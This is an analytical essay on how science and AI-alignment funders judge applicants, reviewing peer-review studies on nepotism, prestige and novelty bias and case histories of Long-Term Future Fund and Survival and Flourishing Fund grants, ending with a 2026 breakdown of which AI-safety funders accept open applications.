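Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, studied closer ties than Li did, using the Swedish Medical Research Council's scores for 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships. The council recorded the connections with applicants that committee members had to declare. Applicants with a connection scored higher for scientific competence than their publications would predict. This advantage was about as large as the one for being a man, which Wennerås equated to 20 extra papers in good journals, according to The Irish Times' *Bias against women forced Swedes to revise criteria for research positions*.

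The council's rules barred members from scoring applicants they were connected to, yet those applicants still received a bonus. It must have come from the other members, who apparently rated a colleague's associates more generously.

Wennerås and Wold could not separate favouritism from knowledge as Li did, because they compared scores with past publications, and the committee may have known something true about an applicant that the publications didn't show. That defence is less convincing for a committee that also marked women down. In 2008, Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten published a repeat of the analysis on later applications to the Swedish council, using the same definition of a tie, as Sandstrom (2011) explains. By then women had a small advantage, but applicants with a connection to a reviewer still received a bonus of about 15 per cent.

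These were small studies of one country's medical research, but they examined ties more like those that worry critics of alignment funding than Li's did. Their applicants were mostly conventional academics competing under project review, so panels that read written proposals can evidently favour insiders too.

### Famous and unknown names

An experiment on a single economics paper gives the clearest measure of how an author's name affects reviewers. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, wrote the paper with his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. For *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), a finance journal invited 3,300 researchers to review it, naming Smith, Inoua or nobody as the author. Famous names attract willing reviewers, who might also be kinder, so the team measured opinions of the paper only among people who had accepted an invitation that named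 no author. It then randomly sent each of them a version naming Smith, Inoua or nobody. The table shows the acceptance rates, from *Pandora's Box*, beside the reviewers' verdicts.

| Author shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% |
| Nobody | 30.7% | 48% |
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% |

The reviewers all read the same text, so its quality cannot explain the difference. A reviewer could reasonably take Smith's name as evidence that the parts they hadn't checked were sound. Still, 42 percentage points is a very large gap when reviewers can read the finished work. Grantmakers judge research that nobody has done yet, so they may rely on an applicant's name even more.

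That experiment used only one paper by one pair of authors, whose names may also have suggested their nationality to reviewers. Other experiments have found smaller effects of prestige. For *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. Neither made much difference. Perhaps reviewers care more about a famous person than about a famous university. If so, a degree from a famous university won't do much for an unknown alignment researcher.

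Computer science is closer to alignment research, and the evidence there suggests that unknown researchers are at a disadvantage. *The present and future of peer review* reports that, at one computing conference, reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely than reviewers who could not to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at top universities and companies. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles at 71 leading computing conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the articles if reviewers could see who had written them, even after the analysis allowed for the conference's size, age and reputation. Conferences choose their own rules, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap, but the gap is consistent with the results of the experiments.

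### How panels treat novel ideas

Hiding applicants' names doesn't make evaluators like unconventional proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, helped an American medical school run a real grant competition for research on an endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers as evaluators and gave each one 15 of the 150 proposals at random, with the applicants' names removed. They measured each proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its standard subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

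Other things being equal, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower on a 10-point scale than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, while among the more conventional proposals a little extra novelty raised scores. Defenders of reputation-based funding would predict that reviewers favour a small step beyond existing work and mark down a large one, even when they don't know whether the author is an insider.

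The size of the penalty depends heavily on what the analysis adjusts for. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal, but not how novel it was, so they adjusted for its topic and presentation and for its author's publications. Without those adjustments, the penalty was only a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. They argue that hidden differences are unlikely to explain the penalty, because adding more controls generally made the estimate larger. They acknowledge that very novel proposals may really have had worse prospects on average.

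Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of roughly one point between the most distant and the closest. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. This seems to contradict Li, whose reviewers favoured work related to their own. One possible explanation is that Li's reviewers favoured the person more than the topic, since they knew whose work it was and had already found it useful enough to cite. If so, an alignment researcher's closest colleagues would be generous to a plan from someone they knew but harsh on the same plan from a stranger. However, nobody has tested the two effects together, and the studies measured closeness differently.

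Scientific journals are less hostile to novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?* examines peer review at 49 journals and finds no strong association between a paper's novelty and its reviewers' recommendations. At the physics journals in the sample, the most novel fifth of papers did slightly better than the least novel fifth. These results are more encouraging for unconventional researchers who have finished a project than for those who need money to start one, because a finished paper can show reviewers that an odd idea worked.

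Records of actual grant competitions mostly agree with the experiment. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises three of them:

- Reinhilde Veugelers and colleagues found that applicants to the European Research Council with a history of risky publications won less often than others, including among researchers with highly cited papers.
- At a Swiss funding programme, scientists with more novel records received lower ratings and fewer awards.
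- In Japan, competitive project grants led to more novel research than universities' internal block funding, but only among high-status scientists. Among low-status scientists, the research from competitive grants was less novel.

The Japanese result suggests that both sides of the dispute over reputation may be partly right. Eminent researchers could win project grants for unconventional proposals, so their standing seems to have protected such work. Researchers without standing did more novel work on money that came with their job than on project grants. The comparison was not randomised, and low-status applicants may have written safer proposals because they expected panels to be cautious, in which case project review narrowed their research before any reviewer read it.

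Discussion among evaluators can further hurt a proposal that has only one enthusiast. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and could change their scores after seeing other people's. Evaluators lowered their scores in response to critical ones more than they raised them in response to favourable ones. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports a related experiment with staff of US medical schools, in which highly cited reviewers changed their scores less than others did. An unusual project may therefore need an enthusiastic supporter who is also highly cited.

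This matters for the S-process because turn-taking protects a champion's project only if the champion still rates it highly after hearing the other recommenders' objections at their meetings. Some of those objections will be good, so a funder wouldn't want to abolish the meetings, but it could compare the recommenders' curves from before and after them to see whether discussion lowers the scores of unusual projects more often than it raises them.

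### Funding people instead of projects

The usual example of funding people in science is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American institution that supports biomedical researchers for years at a time and lets them change direction. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. The NIH grants had shorter terms, predefined deliverables and less tolerance of failure. They weighted the prize winners to make the two groups more alike, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

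HHMI investigators published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took the increase in both hits and flops as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks. But the investigators published more papers overall, so the number of flops alone is not evidence that a larger share of their work failed. Their papers also used more novel keywords and were cited in a wider range of journals.

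According to the science blog Nintil, HHMI's terms may not have caused all of this. The investigators already had more than twice as many top papers on average as the comparison group, and their lead had grown only modestly by the end of their careers. Career totals include papers from before the appointment, however, which would make any later change look smaller. HHMI interviewed its candidates and may have recognised promise that their publication records didn't show. A simpler estimate in the original paper, less vulnerable to trends that predate the appointment, puts the increase in top papers at 43 per cent. That is still a large effect, but HHMI investigators had more money and time as well as more freedom, and the study can't show which of these mattered most.

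The study's most important limitation for the dispute over alignment funding is that both groups consisted of leading researchers, so it cannot show that choosing people by reputation finds better researchers than reading proposals does. At most it shows that researchers with excellent reputations do more important work on generous, flexible terms. It therefore supports only one part of Karnofsky's approach, giving money with few conditions, and a funder could do that for a stranger whose proposal it liked.

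The NIH has a similar scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which funds a broad research programme for five years and is intended for work that other funders would not support. Evaluators compared 35 early winners with HHMI investigators, unsuccessful finalists and ordinary R01 grantees. For the comparison, 94 experts rated 1,923 of the researchers' papers for impact and innovation. The Pioneers did about as well as the HHMI investigators and better than the finalists, who did better than the R01 grantees. But the finalists had slightly weaker records than the Pioneers to begin with, so the Pioneers may have done better because they were already stronger scientists, not because of the award.

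The Pioneer award was also expensive. The same money spent on randomly chosen R01 grants would have paid for about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more total citations. But the Pioneers' best papers were more influential than the best from the random grants, so a funder who believes in hits-based giving might still prefer the award.

The Pioneer evaluators also asked what became of rejected applicants. About 80 per cent pursued their ideas at least in part, with other grants or none, and 24 per cent pursued them completely. These were established scientists with laboratories, which made it easier to continue. Even so, a funder who says that a researcher's agenda would have ended without a reputation-based grant should have evidence, since the Pioneer Award set out to fund such agendas and most rejected applicants continued theirs at least in part.

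Judging people can also introduce new biases. Canada's health research agency introduced seven-year grants based mainly on the applicant's record, and later ended them because of inequities between genders, research areas and institutions. In a 2019 paper in *The Lancet*, Holly Witteman and colleagues used the change of rules as a natural experiment. Women's success rate was 0.9 percentage points below men's when reviewers focused on the proposed science, and 4 points below when they focused on the scientist. The study doesn't measure the effect of ties or unconventional ideas, but it is one of very few to compare the two ways of judging within a single agency.

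A funder who looks closely at people may also reject the odd ones, whose habits an anonymous proposal would not reveal. Warren Weaver, who ran natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation for over 20 years, advised new staff to visit scientists at home and chat with fellowship candidates in their laboratories. He distrusted written references, because everybody inflates them, and preferred to build confidential relationships with many "shrewd and hardheaded scientists". In the notes that Nintil reproduces, Weaver defends attention to personal qualities by citing a man who was almost surely the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees, but who didn't take baths and swore so much that hardly anyone would work with him.

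### How early success becomes entrenched

Merton described how success leads to further success, but it's hard to show that winning a grant, rather than ability, leads to later grants. Thijs Bol and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing Dutch early-career applicants who scored just above the funding line with those who scored just below it. The panel had rated the two groups nearly equal in merit. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that the narrow winners later received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers. The winners had more resources to put into further applications, and many of the losers stopped competing.

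Extra money didn't necessarily produce better science. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that British winners of early-career medical grants later attracted more research income than applicants who lost, but in the sample as a whole their academic output was otherwise no different. Women who won improved their citations and influence relative to women who lost. If alignment grants work like the British ones, a funder who judges its choices by how much support its grantees later attract will overestimate its skill at choosing them.

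*Early-career setback and future career impact* compares junior scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with those who narrowly won one. Those who missed were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but in the long run, those who remained wrote papers that were cited more than the winners' papers. This is partly because less determined people left, although the authors thought that didn't explain the whole difference.

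These academics could often keep a university post after a rejection, but an independent alignment researcher who applies for a salary and is turned down has to find another job. The Dutch evidence therefore probably understates how much a first grant matters to an outsider in alignment, and the encouraging results for rejected applicants who persisted may not apply to alignment at all.

Established researchers may also discourage newcomers without refusing them anything. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied narrow fields of the life sciences after 452 eminent scientists died while still active. The stars' collaborators published less in those fields than collaborators did in similar fields where the star was still alive. Other scientists published about 8 per cent more, and the additional papers drew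 on different literature and were unusually likely to be highly cited. Many people had apparently been reluctant to challenge a field's leader, or had expected little success if they did.

Many of the newcomers to these fields had good records elsewhere but hadn't worked with the star. The study is therefore better evidence about capable researchers who disagree with a field's leading figures than about applicants with no reputation. Alignment is a small field in which a few people shape both the research agenda and the funders' opinions, so the same reluctance is plausible there, though a young field may change its leaders faster than cell biology does.

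### Anonymous review and lotteries

Some funders have tried to protect unorthodox ideas without relying on reputation. Villum Fonden, the Danish foundation that gives its reviewers golden tickets, also hides applicants' identities in its Villum Experiment, a programme for unusual research in science and engineering. Huber and colleagues' results suggest that anonymity should help unknown applicants, since rejections fell from 65 to 48 per cent when Inoua's name was removed. It would also take a large advantage away from established applicants. But Boudreau and colleagues' anonymous evaluators still marked down the most novel proposals, so funders probably need to combine anonymity with the champion's vote to protect ideas that most reviewers dislike.

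Other funders decide partly by lottery. The Swiss National Science Foundation lets its panels draw lots between applications they cannot separate on merit. In 2022 the British Academy began awarding its small research grants by lottery among all applications that met its quality standard, and it later reported that the money was reaching a wider range of people and institutions.

The case for a lottery depends on how well panels can rank the applications that pass. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied about 130,000 successful NIH applications and found that better scores predicted better results, according to Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15 per cent fewer citations. Arturo Casadevall and colleagues looked only at projects in the top 20 per cent and found very little difference between the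 best-ranked projects and those near the 20th percentile. They concluded that panels can tell very good science (the top fifth) from bad (the bottom half) but can do little more, Lab Manager reports.

A lottery substantially lowers the quality of funded research if the funder can tell strong applicants from weak ones. Suppose the same imaginary funder, who knows insiders well and outsiders badly and has equal numbers of each, lowers its bar from 1 to 0.5 and draws lots among everyone who clears it, making as many grants as before. Insiders' success rate falls from 13 to 10 per cent, while outsiders' rises from 3 to 6 per cent. But the chance of funding for an outstanding outsider, with a true quality of 2, rises only from 19 to 21 per cent, so most of the additional outsiders funded are not the ones the funder was failing to recognise. An equally good insider's chance drops from 93 to 35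 per cent, and the average quality of the funded research falls from 1.40 to 0.96.

Drawing lots only among borderline applicants avoids most of this loss. It would also let an alignment funder compare the winners with equally promising losers a few years later to find out what its grants achieve. Nintil recommends explicit randomisation to science funders for much the same reason. The benefit for an unconventional agenda is doubtful, because a panel that dislikes the agenda will reject it before the draw.

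## Case histories of unconventional researchers funded as individuals

Defenders of reputation-based funding can name researchers with unusual agendas who received a salary because somebody already believed in them. The Long-Term Future Fund offers some of the best-documented examples because its managers publicly explained many of their grants. Its *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019) cover 23 grants totalling $923,150, which the managers chose from open applications through independent votes and discussion. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation.

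Four of these grants, each of $30,000, went to Alex Turner, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo for theoretical research far from mainstream machine learning. A manager already knew Turner's writing and had talked repeatedly with the other three, so all four were insiders with unconventional agendas. Critics and defenders of reputation-based funding would both have expected them to get money. Their cases are useful mainly for the managers' stated reasons and for hints about whether a panel would have refused them.

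### A researcher whose project the manager doubted

Turner was in the third year of a computer science doctorate and lived on a teaching assistantship. He asked for one or more terms of funding so that he could spend more time on alignment. The previous summer he had devised Attainable Utility Preservation, a way to stop a powerful AI system from causing large side effects while it pursues a badly specified goal. The designers pick some auxiliary goals, which need not be goals that anyone cares about. Before acting, the system estimates how well it could pursue each of them after the action and how well it could pursue them after doing nothing. It then subtracts a penalty for the difference:

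score = reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is how well the system could do at auxiliary goal i, and λ sets how cautious it should be. A system that makes paperclips would lose points for wrecking its own factory or taking over the one next door, because either would change what it could achieve later. Turner wanted an equation under which even a paperclip maximiser would make only a few thousand paperclips.

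Oliver Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, recommended the grant. He had watched Turner work in public on LessWrong, where Turner reviewed mathematics textbooks, asked readers what to study and posted his ideas early to get criticism. Habryka liked that Turner had started on open problems long before finishing the usual recommended reading. He also mentioned that Turner had recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team.

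Habryka thought much less of the project. He considered research on impact measures "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and various other researchers had told him the same. He asked readers to see the grant as an endorsement of how Turner worked rather than of the research direction.

In addition to considering Turner's posts, Habryka spoke to alignment researchers whose judgment he trusted and who were excited about impact measures. He wrote that without their endorsement he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none, for fear of drawing attention away from better approaches and spreading philosophical assumptions he found dubious. He admitted that he did not follow the field closely enough to put much weight on his own view.

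This is fairly good evidence for the defenders of reputation-based funding. Habryka would presumably have rejected the plan on his own judgment, and he went against his own opinion, which is harder than going against that of distant academics. But the researchers who changed his mind liked both the project and Turner, so a panel that included two or three of them might have funded him too. A student with the same proposal but no posts would have had more trouble, because Habryka would have lacked his main reason for excitement.

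Turner also had a salary and a university place already, so without the LTFF grant he would probably have continued his research more slowly, as most rejected applicants for the NIH's Pioneer Award did.

Turner's later career suggests that mainstream reviewers were not closed to his ideas. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted a paper by Turner and his co-authors on Attainable Utility Preservation in 2020. In 2021 it accepted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, in which they proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. Those reviewers had theorems and experiments to judge, whereas a grant panel in 2019 would have had mostly plans, so their approval doesn't show that a panel would have funded him. Turner finished his doctorate, later joined Google DeepMind and turned to steering language models' behaviour by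 altering their internal activity. His move away from impact measures is consistent with Habryka's doubts about that project, and his record since then supports Habryka's confidence in him.

### Three theorists known from conversation

Alex Zhu, another manager, recommended the other three grants. He described all three projects as "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague ideas about AI precise enough to reason with. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that spent many years on the mathematical foundations of alignment.

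| Researcher | Research question | Background that Zhu gave |
|---|---|---|
| Nikhil Kunapuli | What can ecosystems teach about exploring safely and coping with unfamiliar conditions? | A summer at the New England Complex Systems Institute; six months as co-founder and chief operating officer of an AI hardware start-up |
| Anand Srinivasan | Can researchers prove what an AI system is able to represent, given its architecture and training? | Machine-learning work before he dropped out of MIT; two years managing six engineers at a company he had founded with Zhu |
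| David Girardo | What are the basic elements from which minds build hierarchies of abstractions? | Experience with type theory, category theory, differential geometry and theoretical neuroscience |

Kunapuli's methods were unconventional, but his ideas were less outlandish than the labels suggest. He observed that a helpful mutation in one species changes the conditions for every other species around it, yet most mutations neither kill the organism nor bring down the ecosystem. He wanted to know how nature experiments so safely. Machine-learning researchers ask similar questions when they study safe exploration and unfamiliar conditions.

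Srinivasan started from the intuition that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can only represent patterns on a board and possible future moves. However well it plays, it cannot represent a plan to seize power. Srinivasan hoped to turn such intuitions into proofs that would also work for systems whose limits are less obvious.

Zhu gave nearly the same reason for all three grants. He found their research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked with them. Girardo also had a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI. Zhu clearly gave the project descriptions some weight, since he quoted a long passage from Kunapuli's application. But he mentioned no milestones and no earlier alignment research by any of the three.

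A panel would probably have refused at least some of these applications. Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators marked down very novel proposals, and an academic panel would also have looked for publications. This is an inference, because there is no sign that a panel ever saw the proposals. It is also unclear whether refusing them would have been a mistake, since none of the three agendas seems to have become as familiar in the field by 2026 as Turner's results on power-seeking. But that would be a lot to achieve with $30,000, and a funder who believes in hits-based giving would expect most such grants to produce little.

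The same grants are also evidence for the critics' view. Zhu's main criterion depended on what he had learned from talking with people, so an equally able stranger with equally odd ideas could not meet it. This could be true even if he was scrupulously fair, as in the model of unequal information.

Srinivasan's case shows how hard it is to separate knowledge from favouritism in a single grant. Running a company with someone for two years provides the kind of long acquaintance that Karnofsky trusted, but it might also make anyone generous towards them. Although Zhu disclosed the connection, a donor reading his explanation still couldn't tell how much of his enthusiasm came from knowledge and how much from favouritism. Li needed tens of thousands of applications to separate the two effects at the NIH.

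Donors could check Habryka's opinion of Turner more easily because they could read the same posts, whereas Zhu's conversations left them nothing to read. The Long-Term Future Fund partly made up for this by having MIRI researchers assess the quality of all three people's work. MIRI understood this style of research better than almost anyone, but it also shared many of its assumptions. A bad assessment from MIRI would therefore have been damaging, but a good one would not have persuaded a sceptic of the whole approach. MIRI also had connections to the grants, since Benson-Tilsen had vouched for Girardo and MIRI itself received $50,000 in the same round.

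### Other grants in the same round

These explanations cover only people who got money. If Zhu turned down three other theorists whom he also enjoyed talking to, or if the fund rejected a brilliant stranger, the published reasons would look the same. The manager who liked each grant most wrote its explanation, so colleagues' objections mostly go unrecorded. Habryka's explanations are more trustworthy than most official justifications, because he wrote that he had tried to give his actual reasons even though some of his grants had arguments that were easier to defend publicly. But four grants picked as examples because they are strange can make a fund look more adventurous than it was.

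In the same round, reputation also decided grants to people whose plans an ordinary academic panel could have judged. Matt Wage, another manager, recommended $40,000 for Shahar Avin, mostly to hire a research assistant for role-playing exercises about AI strategy. He cited Avin's past work and recommendations from several people the managers trusted. Lucius Caviola received $50,000 for a two-year postdoctoral position at Harvard in the psychology of effective altruism, and an academic the managers trusted had a positive impression of him. Neither researcher obviously needed protection from a panel. Both may have deserved the money, but defenders of reputation-based funding can't count such grants as evidence that it protects unconventional research.

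Tegan McCaslin's grant comes closest to the forum writer's half-page plan. She asked for $30,000 to study AI forecasting and strategy, and planned to spend a short time on new ideas and pilot tests before choosing a project. Habryka had read only a little of her research and found it promising, but wrote that this was not his reason for the grant. McCaslin had been part of the existential risk network for several years and had recently left a research organisation, and he thought she was well placed to find a valuable role if she had some time. He wrote that he would want to read much more of her work and talk with her much more before giving her a second grant for solo research.

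A panel would have had very little to score in such an application. But McCaslin's subject was not unorthodox among her funders. The grant let a known person choose what to work on, which is a benefit of reputation-based funding, but a different one from protecting an agenda that others reject.

The managers also funded someone they did not know. Mikhail Yagudin received $28,000 to give medallists at two mathematics competitions copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that teaches scientific reasoning. Habryka had never met Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him or his team. He called this the weakest link in the argument. He was persuaded by the plan itself, the limited harm it could do, and the team's cooperation with two groups that had managed similar projects.

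Yagudin was therefore an outsider who won funding mostly on the strength of his project, which the fund's own circle found easy to like. Habryka pointed out that the novel had drawn many leading people into the community, including some of that round's grantees and some of the managers. People elsewhere might have thought the idea eccentric, but it was close to orthodox among these grantmakers. None of the grants described here went to an outsider whose alignment agenda the managers' circle would have found strange.

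### Theorists and the averaging test

Six years later, individual theorists could receive far larger sums. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, an independent researcher who publishes mostly on LessWrong. Wentworth studies whether different minds that learn about the same world end up with the same high-level concepts. If they do, people might be able to locate a concept such as "tree" or "human" inside an AI system and use it to specify what the system should do. The grant's published purpose was general support, not a particular project.

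The fund also published how much of each recommendation in that round came from its simulated average, which gives a rare clue to what would have happened if the recommenders had averaged their opinions. The table shows Wentworth's figures beside those of four other recipients who work mainly on theory. David Lorell is Wentworth's collaborator, and CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is Vanessa Kosoy's group, which is trying to build a mathematical theory of learning agents.

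| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |

All five had support on two tracks, so at least two recommenders wanted to fund each of them. Between 12 and 31 per cent of their money came from the simulated average, compared with about a tenth in the round as a whole, so these theorists did at least as well under the average as the typical recipient. AI Safety Camp, which got nothing from the average, is a much better example of a project that may have needed a champion.

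In this test, a positive figure is more informative than a zero. A positive figure means that the applicant still ranked highly on the recommenders' average curve when the simulated recommender's turn came. A zero does not prove that averaging would have shut the applicant out, because other recommenders may already have given enough.

Averaging these recommenders' opinions is also quite different from asking an academic panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund picked people who care about AI risk, and they knew who the applicants were. Two of the six on the Main Track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, are leaders of MIRI. A panel of machine-learning professors might well have rejected all five applicants. The figures suggest that the fund protected these theorists from outside opinion and faced little opposition from its own recommenders.

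Most of Wentworth's money came from a $200,000 Speculation Grant he had already received. The grant counted towards his total, so the recommenders added only $58,000. They added nothing for James Payor, whose $210,000 Speculation Grant was already larger than their eventual recommendation. In both cases, the important decision was made by Speculators, who can approve grants from their own budgets without waiting for a group to agree. The Eisenstat Research Program, however, had received only $20,000 in advance.

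### The withdrawal of Wentworth's 2026 recommendation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended Wentworth again in 2026. It published the recommendation on 30 September and publicly withdrew it on 3 October. According to Manifund, the fund said it had learned after the announcement of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The funders would not pay the rest of the recommended sum, but the fund had already paid out an earlier Speculation Grant. Wentworth no longer appears on the list of recommendations.

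Manifund does not identify the statements or report a reply from Wentworth, so readers cannot judge from its account whether the fund was right. Donors don't owe anyone a grant, and they may have good reasons to stop supporting someone whose public conduct they find repugnant. The case matters to the dispute over reputation because the reason Manifund quotes concerns Wentworth's statements and the fund's values, and includes no criticism of his research, which the recommenders had backed only days before.

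Funding based on a researcher's reputation can therefore end when the reputation is lost, regardless of how the research is going. Project review offers limited protection against this. A funder that judged a plan to be good still has that assessment after falling out with the plan's author, and might look for someone else to carry it out. A funder that gave a researcher general support because of his reputation has much less reason to continue once it no longer wants to be associated with him. Universities and public agencies also cut ties with people over their conduct, but a researcher with an academic post usually has an employer, a contract and some way to appeal, while an independent researcher may have none of these and depend entirely on the next grant.

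Defenders could reply that they never promised this kind of protection, and that nothing in Manifund's account suggests Wentworth lost the money because of hostility to his research. That seems fair, but when an agenda depends heavily on one person, losing that person's salary can hurt it as badly as a hostile review would. In 2025, at least, the separate recommendation for Lorell meant that their shared line of research did not depend entirely on Wentworth's funding.

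The withdrawal may also affect researchers who have never lost a grant. Habryka could trust Turner's way of working because Turner thought aloud in public, including about ideas that might have turned out to be foolish. A researcher who expects funders to read everything they write, on any subject, has a reason to write less or write more carefully. Funders would then have less of the evidence that makes reputation-based funding defensible. One withdrawal isn't enough to tell how large this effect is, and a researcher who sticks to technical subjects might not feel it at all.

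Paying in advance would reduce the danger. In 2026 Wentworth lost money that funders had not yet handed over, but the withdrawal could no longer affect the Speculation Grant. A funder that wanted to protect unconventional people from changes in their standing could pay for two or three years at once, or commit to long-term support as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. It would then have to accept that it might keep funding some people it regretted choosing.

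Other applicants in the 2026 round also learned that a recommender's support might not be enough. Ethan Ashkie is chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process. In an update on 9 September, before the dispute over Wentworth, he acknowledged that the round had caused "backlash from some Evaluators" and that the company had not facilitated some of the grants they had recommended. A single recommender can therefore get a project funded only if the company agrees to arrange the grant.

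The company has since described an Advisory Organizations Panel of nine outside organisations, which it consulted on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were disputed. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The company stressed that the panel has no power to decide, and said its earlier messages had wrongly presented the panel as able to approve or veto grants.

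Asking separately about harm is a sensible answer to the unilateralist's curse, but the outcome depends on whom the company asks. It has named four of the nine organisations it asks: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All but the Center for Human-Compatible AI are listed as recipients in the fund's 2025 recommendations. If a researcher's agenda implies that established organisations are doing the wrong work, some of those organisations could be advising on whether the agenda is dangerous.

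## Who received the money: evidence from grant records

Either side of the dispute can pick case histories that suit it, but a grant list also includes recipients nobody would choose as an example. Grant lists rarely show who knew whom, so they are weak evidence about favouritism. They are better evidence of how much money a stranger can apply for, and of whether a lone enthusiastic evaluator really funds research that others pass over.

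### Money that a stranger can apply for

In November 2026, Manifund estimated how much each of its thirteen funders would give to AI safety that year. Six take general applications, in which people propose projects of their own choosing. The other seven mostly find their own grantees, though some also invite proposals on subjects they choose.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | General applications | What a stranger can do |
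|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | No | Answer open calls on field-building, events and new organisations |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $250 million | No | Nothing; it has no application route for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $200 million | No | Wait for an occasional call |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $100 million | No | Send an email, which will probably get no reply |
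| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | $100 million | No | Wait for a call |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Yes | Fill in a form and hope for a Speculator's approval |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Yes | Fill in a form |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which fills urgent gaps | $40 million | No | Post a proposal on Manifund, where it makes some of its grants |
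| Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $20 million | No | Wait for a call, mainly for academics |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | $11 million | Yes | Fill in a form |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | $10 million | Yes | Send a CV and a short proposal |
| Manifund | $8 million | Yes | Post a public proposal |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | Yes | Fill in a form |

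The six open funders expect to give $142 million (64 + 45 + 11 + 10 + 8 + 4), or 7.7 per cent of the $1,852 million total. Coefficient's largest grant of the year, $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, is more than all six expect to give combined.

The 8 per cent figure is rough, mainly because Coefficient's $1 billion covers every kind of catastrophic risk, not just AI. Its two relevant funds listed $409 million for 2025. If its AI giving had stayed at that level, the open share in 2026 would be 11 per cent, and even leaving Coefficient out raises the share only to 17 per cent. Some money is also counted twice, but too little to change the share much. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons.

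A more serious objection is that funders that don't take general applications still run open calls. Coefficient's Project Tailwind invites people to found new AI safety organisations, with funding starting at $200,000. Astralis Foundation, with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The first application form for that call was meant to take under an hour. Schmidt Sciences ran three calls in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of systems with many AI agents.

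The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs an open call, the Alignment Project, which has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

These calls mostly help outsiders with conventional agendas, the people whom critics of reputation-based funding expect to lose out. A competent stranger who works on interpretability could answer Schmidt's call without knowing anyone there, but someone who thinks the whole field is asking the wrong questions will rarely find a call for the questions they want to study. So the 8 per cent is best understood as the share of money for which strangers can propose their own ideas. They can compete for a larger share if they are willing to work on topics the funder has chosen.

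Some of the $142 million is also less open than the rest. Almost half of it comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where Speculators filter the applications. Of the 88 recommendations that SFF published in 2025, 82 went to applicants who already had a Speculation Grant. A Speculator can approve a stranger based on the application form, and many of those grants were for only $10,000 to $30,000, so applicants may not need to be well known to a Speculator. The Speculators now share a budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began, which should make approval somewhat easier to get. Without SFF, the open share of all funding is 4 per cent.

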